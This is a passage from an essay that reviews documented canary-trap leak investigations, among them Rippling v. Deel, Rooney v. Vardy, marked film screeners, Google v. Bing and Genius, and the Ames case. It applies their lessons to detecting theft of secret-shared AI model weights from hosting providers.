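The software company Rippling also had a suspect before it set its trap. According to Yona's *Lawsuit Over Corporate Espionage Sounds Like a Raw 'Deel'*, the company began an internal investigation after Deel, a competitor in payroll and personnel software, apparently used private contact details to recruit Rippling's staff. In February 2025 a reporter contacted Rippling about internal Slack messages that had reached Deel. Rippling looked for employees who had searched Slack for the relevant words and found Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Dublin. According to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy* (2025), he had searched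 Slack more than 6,000 times, and had looked up the word "Deel" an average of 23 times a day for four months.

Rippling now wanted to show who was receiving the information. It sent a letter to Deel's chairman and finance chief (the same person), Deel's head of US legal affairs, and a lawyer at an outside firm. The letter mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that it contained messages of interest to Deel. Rippling says that nobody had ever used the channel and that O'Brien searched for it within hours of the letter going out.

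Rippling gave a channel name to the suspected buyer and waited for the insider to search for it, whereas most canary traps give a secret to the suspected leaker and wait for it to appear outside. Rippling's approach is clever because the request comes from someone the insider trusts. But all three recipients got the same channel name, so the search couldn't show which of them had passed it on. Giving each recipient a different name might have made that possible.

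The strength of this evidence also depends on whether the channel was really empty. Yona writes that it contained redacted information and that the employee searched for the name of someone who had posted there. If the channel held messages about Deel, his usual searches could have led him to it without the letter. The timing would still be suspicious, but less conclusive than a search for a name that existed nowhere else.

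The trap quickly led to other evidence. In an affidavit to an Irish court, O'Brien said that Deel had paid him to spy (Morse, 2025, *The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets*). He said he received $6,000 in November and further payments each month, and that Deel's lawyers asked him to destroy his old phone with an axe.

Deel denies Rippling's claims. In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer let the racketeering and trade secret claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). His decision doesn't establish that the claims are true. In his written ruling, quoted in Rippling's *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*, he considered what would follow "if the allegations are taken as true".

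In the latest ruling, on 25 September 2026, Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, according to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026). Deel had alleged that O'Brien was really a whistleblower and that Rippling had pressured him to tell a false story. The case continues, and Breyer has not yet ruled on what the trap proved.

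### Coleen Rooney's false stories

The best-documented canary trap is probably the one that Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, set on Instagram. Posts she had shared only with approved followers kept appearing in the British newspaper *The Sun*. According to *Vardy 0* (2022), a barrister's post on the UK Human Rights Blog, she then invented stories and showed them only to the account of Rebekah Vardy, who is married to another footballer. The Irish news site The Journal lists three stories: a trip to Mexico for a "gender selection" procedure, a planned return to television, and a flooded basement.

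On 9 October 2019 Rooney announced that the leaks came from Vardy's account. Vardy sued for libel and lost in July 2022. The court's press summary, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2022), lists eight posts that the court found Vardy had a part in disclosing. They include two of the three planted stories, the ones about gender selection and the basement, but not the television story.

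Rooney's post named Vardy's account, but an earlier ruling held that readers would understand it as an accusation against Vardy herself. Rooney therefore had to prove that Vardy was responsible for the leaks, while the trap had shown only that they came from her account. Vardy argued that her agent, Caroline Watt, might have been involved without her knowledge. The judge found that Watt probably did pass the posts to the newspaper, but that Vardy "knew of and condoned this behaviour" and sent Watt screenshots of Rooney's posts (judgment quoted by Inforrm, a media law blog, 2022).

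That finding rested largely on messages between Vardy and Watt. After Rooney complained publicly that someone she trusted was leaking, Watt told Vardy, "it wasn't someone she trusted. It was me". Other messages were missing, and Watt said her phone had fallen into the sea shortly after the court ordered its inspection. The judge concluded that Watt had probably dropped it on purpose and that Vardy had probably deleted her own copy of the chat. The judge inferred that the missing data would have supported Rooney.

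Rooney won because the accusation was substantially true. She also argued that publishing it was in the public interest, but the judge rejected this defence, mainly because Rooney had given Vardy no chance to respond first. If a developer in England publicly accused a host after a trap went off and couldn't prove the accusation, its public interest defence could fail for the same reason.

Rooney's trap cost nothing, but she faced a large legal bill even though she won. BBC's *Vardy must pay £1.4m of Rooney's 'Wagatha' legal costs* puts Rooney's costs at more than £1.8 million, of which Vardy must pay more than £1.4 million.

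### A different version for each recipient

Rooney could use one false story at a time because she already suspected one account. An investigator with many suspects can give each a slightly different version of the same real information.

The film producer Harve Bennett used a canary trap with early scripts of *Star Trek III*. Fans had been complaining about plot developments before the studio announced them, so he made each copy subtly different. When fans learned that the film would destroy the starship *Enterprise*, Bennett traced the leaked script to the copy belonging to *Star Trek*'s creator, Gene Roddenberry. Bennett could do nothing about it, because Roddenberry was protected by his standing with the fans. A developer might likewise be unable to act against a host it can't replace.

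Tesla's canary trap in about 2008 apparently failed because an executive didn't know about it. After a series of leaks, Elon Musk reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email about a new confidentiality agreement. The gossip site Gawker reported in 2009 that the company's general counsel then forwarded his own copy to the staff. Any employee could then leak that version without being identified.

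Musk described a more successful outcome on Twitter in 2022. He said the company had identified the leaker by putting either one or two spaces between sentences, in a different pattern for each email. Ten gaps between sentences would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different emails. He may have been describing another attempt, and there seems to be no independent record that would confirm what happened.

A model developer could repeat the general counsel's mistake. Suppose its hosts in Germany and Canada have shares with different marks. If the Canadian hosts lose their files and an engineer restores service by copying the German shares, both groups of hosts will have the German mark. A stolen model with that mark could then have come from either country. Whoever restores backups would have to know about the marks, or at least know never to move shares between groups.

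Marked copies have also led to dismissals. In December 2020 the British member of parliament Andrew Lewer lost his post as a ministerial aide after a letter warning against leaks, itself a canary trap, appeared on the political website Guido Fawkes. In 2023 Apple reportedly fired an employee after sending staff emails with different combinations of software release dates. In cases like these, the public usually learns that someone lost a job, but not how the employer ruled out others who could have read the same copy.

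Carmine Caridi's case is better documented. Caridi was an actor and a member of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars. Studios send members advance copies of films, called screeners, and by the 2003–04 season they were marking each one individually. When a copy of *Something's Gotta Give* appeared on the internet in January 2004, investigators traced it to Caridi's tape. He had been sending his screeners to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois who copied them.

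The Academy expelled Caridi, and a federal court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. about $300,000 over two other films. Sprague pleaded guilty to copyright infringement and died before his sentencing. The mark led investigators to the tape's recipient, and they then had to find out what he had done with it.

Caridi's case is one of the closest to copied shares because the mark was part of the film he wanted, so he couldn't pass on the film without it. The studios didn't need to suspect him beforehand, even though thousands of other members received screeners. But they identified him only because the film reached the public.

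In 2026 a separatist group in the Canadian province of Alberta obtained the electoral database without permission. Ars Technica reported in May that a canary trap had identified the Republican Party of Alberta as the source. As with Caridi's tape, the trap was in the data before anyone knew of the leak, and whoever copied the whole database copied the trap too.

Companies that sell mailing lists have an even easier way to detect misuse. They add a few of their own addresses to the list, so a customer who reuses it without paying again also sends mail to the seller. The seller doesn't have to search for the misused copy, whereas a developer would have to search for a stolen model.

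### Marks in copied data

Two disputes over web data show how hard it can be to get from a mark to the route by which someone copied it.

In 2010 Google noticed that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave the same first result as Google for a misspelled medical term, even though Bing showed no sign of having corrected the spelling. To test whether Bing was copying, Google's engineers invented about 100 search terms, mostly nonsense, and made an unrelated page the top result for each. For example, "hiybbprqag" led to a seating plan for a Los Angeles theatre.

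About 20 engineers then took laptops home, searched Google for these terms in Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar installed, and clicked on the planted results. Within a few weeks, seven to nine of the 100 planted results appeared on Bing. Google announced the experiment in February 2011 in an article by Danny Sullivan on Search Engine Land.

Even one match would have been hard to explain as coincidence, but Google needed many terms to be likely to get one, because only about 8% of them produced a match. If each term had an independent 8% chance of appearing, ten terms would have given Google only a 57% chance of seeing at least one match (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). With 100 terms, getting no matches was very unlikely.

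Microsoft didn't dispute that the planted results had appeared. It said that clicks from users who had agreed to share them were one of more than 1,000 signals Bing learned from, and that Google had engineered an extreme case. Both accounts could be true, since the engineers' clicks had carried the information from Google to Bing. The companies disagreed about whether to call this copying. A developer that finds its own mark in text from another company's model could face a similar dispute.

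The lyrics website Genius had long suspected that Google was displaying lyrics from its pages, so it began to vary the apostrophes in some songs. The 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes were curly and the rest were straight. With straight apostrophes as dots and curly ones as dashes, the first 22 spell "red handed" in Morse code. The chance of producing that pattern by picking between the two types at random is 1 in 2²², or about 1 in 4 million.

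In June 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Genius had found its pattern in more than 100 songs on Google. Google said it licensed lyrics from other companies, and one of them, LyricFind, said it might have unknowingly taken Genius's text from another source. The pattern was strong evidence that the text came from Genius, but it couldn't show who had copied it from there.

Genius sued both companies, but a federal judge dismissed the case before trial in 2020, an appeals court agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023. Genius lost because of copyright law, not because of the marks. It didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the courts held that its claim for breach of its website's terms was a copyright claim in another form, which it had no right to bring.

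A weight developer would probably have a stronger case, because it made the weights and can rely on trade secret law and signed contracts with its hosts. It should still decide what it would sue for before it designs the marks. Evidence that a model is a copy helps a claim against whoever is running it, but a claim against a particular host also requires evidence that the copy came from that host.

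The apostrophe pattern was also easy to remove. Replacing every curly apostrophe with a straight one would have erased it without changing a word, much as a thief can remove a very small mark in the weights by rounding them.

### Searches that didn't find the source

Failures are harder to document. The CIA's search for the source later identified as Aldrich Ames is one of the few long investigations with detailed official reports. Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985. He exposed people in the Soviet Union who were secretly working for the CIA and the FBI, at least ten of whom were executed. The agencies could see that something was wrong because their sources began to disappear, a warning that a developer whose shares have been copied would not get.

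Investigators considered whether a former officer, Edward Lee Howard, had betrayed the sources, whether a guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy, and whether the KGB was reading the CIA's communications. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the CIA tested its communications systems in the United States and Moscow and found no penetration. It is unclear from the published summary whether these tests used planted messages, so they are not evidence that a canary trap failed.

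The tests helped narrow the search, but ruling out the communications didn't identify anyone. If four explanations had seemed equally likely, ruling one out would have raised the probability of each of the others from 25% to 33%. By 1988 the FBI's experts were convinced that a person was responsible.

Using a canary trap to identify an individual leaker would have been difficult. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General says about 40 CIA employees had access to all the compromised cases, and as many as 250 people in the FBI's Washington office probably knew about the Bureau's own lost sources. To test the 40, the CIA would have needed to give each of them a different believable secret, keep them from sharing what they were told with each other, and find out which secret had reached Moscow.

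Ames also had a good chance of hearing about such a trap. He had worked in the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, and after moving to Rome in 1986 he coordinated operations with double agents, people who pretend to spy for the other side. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the case describes a letter in which the KGB told Ames what it wanted to know next, and information about double agents was one of its priorities. The KGB was thus asking its source inside the CIA which of its other sources were false, much as a buyer of stolen weights might ask a host's administrator which files are decoys.

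Other methods also failed to expose Ames. He passed a lie-detector test in 1986, although the FBI later saw signs of deception in the charts. Colleagues in Rome noticed his spending and his unreported meetings, but nobody recorded either. In 1989 a CIA employee reported that Ames had bought a $540,000 house on a salary of at most $50,000, and the agency soon learned that he had paid in cash.

The most compelling evidence against Ames was in his bank records. Several times in 1985 and 1986, he met a Soviet diplomat and deposited large amounts of cash the next business day. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, investigators could have found this pattern in 1987 or 1988, but they didn't request the records until the summer of 1992. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, nearly nine years after he began spying. Rippling also relies on payments as evidence, quoting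 the judge's discussion of an alleged $6,000 transfer to O'Brien from the wife of a Deel executive.

Britain's barium meals have left even less of a public record. Wright spent years trying to prove that Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5, had been a Soviet agent, but never did. A government inquiry in the 1970s found no proof either, and MI5's authorised history, published in 2009, rejects the accusation. If investigators used barium meals in that search and got no results, Hollis may have recognised the bait or may have been innocent, so the search can't be counted as a failure of the method.

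### Why there is no success rate

These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people are much more likely to publicize traps that worked than traps that failed. Rooney announced her result publicly, and Rippling issued a press release on the day it sued. An investigator whose trap caught nobody has little reason to tell anyone and may want to reuse it.

Suppose investigators set 100 traps and 20 of them catch someone. If half of the successes become public but only one in 20 of the failures does, the public hears of ten successes and four failures. The apparent success rate is then 71%, although the real one is 20%. In general, if s is the real rate and successes and failures become public with probabilities a and b, the apparent rate is

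sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Nobody knows a or b for canary traps. Known cases can also undercount successes, because some stay secret. An employer may dismiss a leaker quietly, and a spy agency that identifies a double agent may keep feeding them false information. An investigator may also never learn that a trap failed. If Tesla's general counsel had forwarded the email privately to one colleague, Musk might have accused the wrong person and counted the trap as a success.

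Even a complete record of past canary traps wouldn't show how often they discover thefts that nobody has noticed, which is the rate a model developer needs. Rooney set her traps after narrowing the search to one account, and Rippling set its trap after narrowing the search to one employee. Success at catching a known suspect is weak evidence that a trap would discover an unnoticed theft.

### What the successful traps had in common

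The table compares the best-documented successes. Rippling's result still depends on allegations that Deel denies.

| Case | Possible sources | What raised suspicion before the trap | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll | One intruder | A 75-cent accounting error | Stoll's own computer, then his post |
| Rippling | One employee and three recipients of a letter | A reporter's questions and search logs | Rippling's own Slack logs |
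| Rooney | One account | Earlier stories in *The Sun* | *The Sun* |
| Caridi | Thousands of Academy members | Film piracy in general, but nothing about him | The internet |
| Google and Bing | One company | Matching results for a misspelled word | Bing's public results |
| Genius | One company, with several possible suppliers | Matching lyrics | Google's public results |

Most of these investigators had few suspects, but Caridi's case shows that a canary trap can work without a short list. A false story shown to one account can test only that account, whereas individually marked tapes test every recipient at once. Investigators need a short list only when they can't make enough different versions, as with a spoken secret or a believable lie.

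Prior suspicion mattered in a similar way. Rooney, Rippling and Stoll were each able to design bait for a particular person only because that person had already left traces. The studios needed no suspect because they marked every tape in advance.

All six results appeared either in public or in records that the investigator controlled and the suspect didn't. O'Brien, for example, couldn't remove his searches from Rippling's Slack logs because he was a payroll manager, not the Slack administrator.

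The leaks in the table also happened repeatedly. Rooney's stories, O'Brien's searches and the intruder's visits had all gone on for months or years. If any of them had stopped after the first leak, a trap set afterwards would have caught nothing. Google and Genius likewise needed the copying to continue after they planted their marks.

### Which of these conditions hold for copied shares?

A model developer has only a few hosts to suspect. If there are three hosts and any two shares can recover the model, the developer has to distinguish among only three pairs, compared with thousands of Academy members. The people with access to those hosts are harder to count, and a mark can't show which of them was responsible.

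A developer is much less likely to suspect a theft of model weights beforehand. The CIA knew that it was losing sources, and Rooney could read her private news in the paper, but a developer whose shares have been copied sees nothing missing. Suspicion would probably have to come from elsewhere, such as a reporter, a colleague who notices an employee's sudden wealth, or a rival model that resembles the developer's too closely.

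The developer also can't count on a second theft, because a thief who already has the model may never return. Bait designed after the first warning would then be too late, so the marks have to be in the shares from the start, as they were in the screeners. But the thief might return when the developer releases a better model, and a buyer who has paid for one version is likely to want the next. The developer could then set a trap for a particular suspect.

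Rippling's method could be adapted for this. Suppose the developer suspects that a rival company is paying someone at host B. In ordinary legal correspondence with the rival's lawyers, the developer could mention a recovery guide with an invented name. It would create an entry with that name in a document library that it runs and that staff at every host can search. If someone at host B looks for the guide the next day, the developer has evidence of a connection between host B and the rival.

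This might catch even host B's administrator. Their knowledge of host B doesn't help them judge a document the buyer has asked for, and they can't delete the search from the developer's log. The developer should give each recipient of the letter a different name for the guide, which Rippling didn't do. But the method works only if the developer already suspects a particular buyer, and it fails if the buyer never asks for anything more or if the insider is careful enough not to search.

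An investigator can find a mark like the one on Caridi's tape only by obtaining the stolen copy or something made with it. The KGB's use of Ames's information was visible because sources disappeared, but someone could use a stolen model privately without causing any effect that the developer could recognise.

If a trap works, the developer should secure other evidence before anyone at the host finds out. O'Brien says Deel's lawyers wanted him to destroy his phone, and Watt's phone ended up in the sea. A host's administrator could wipe the access logs far more easily. The developer could collect those logs through its routine requests, or ask a court to order the host to preserve them, before telling the host what it had found.
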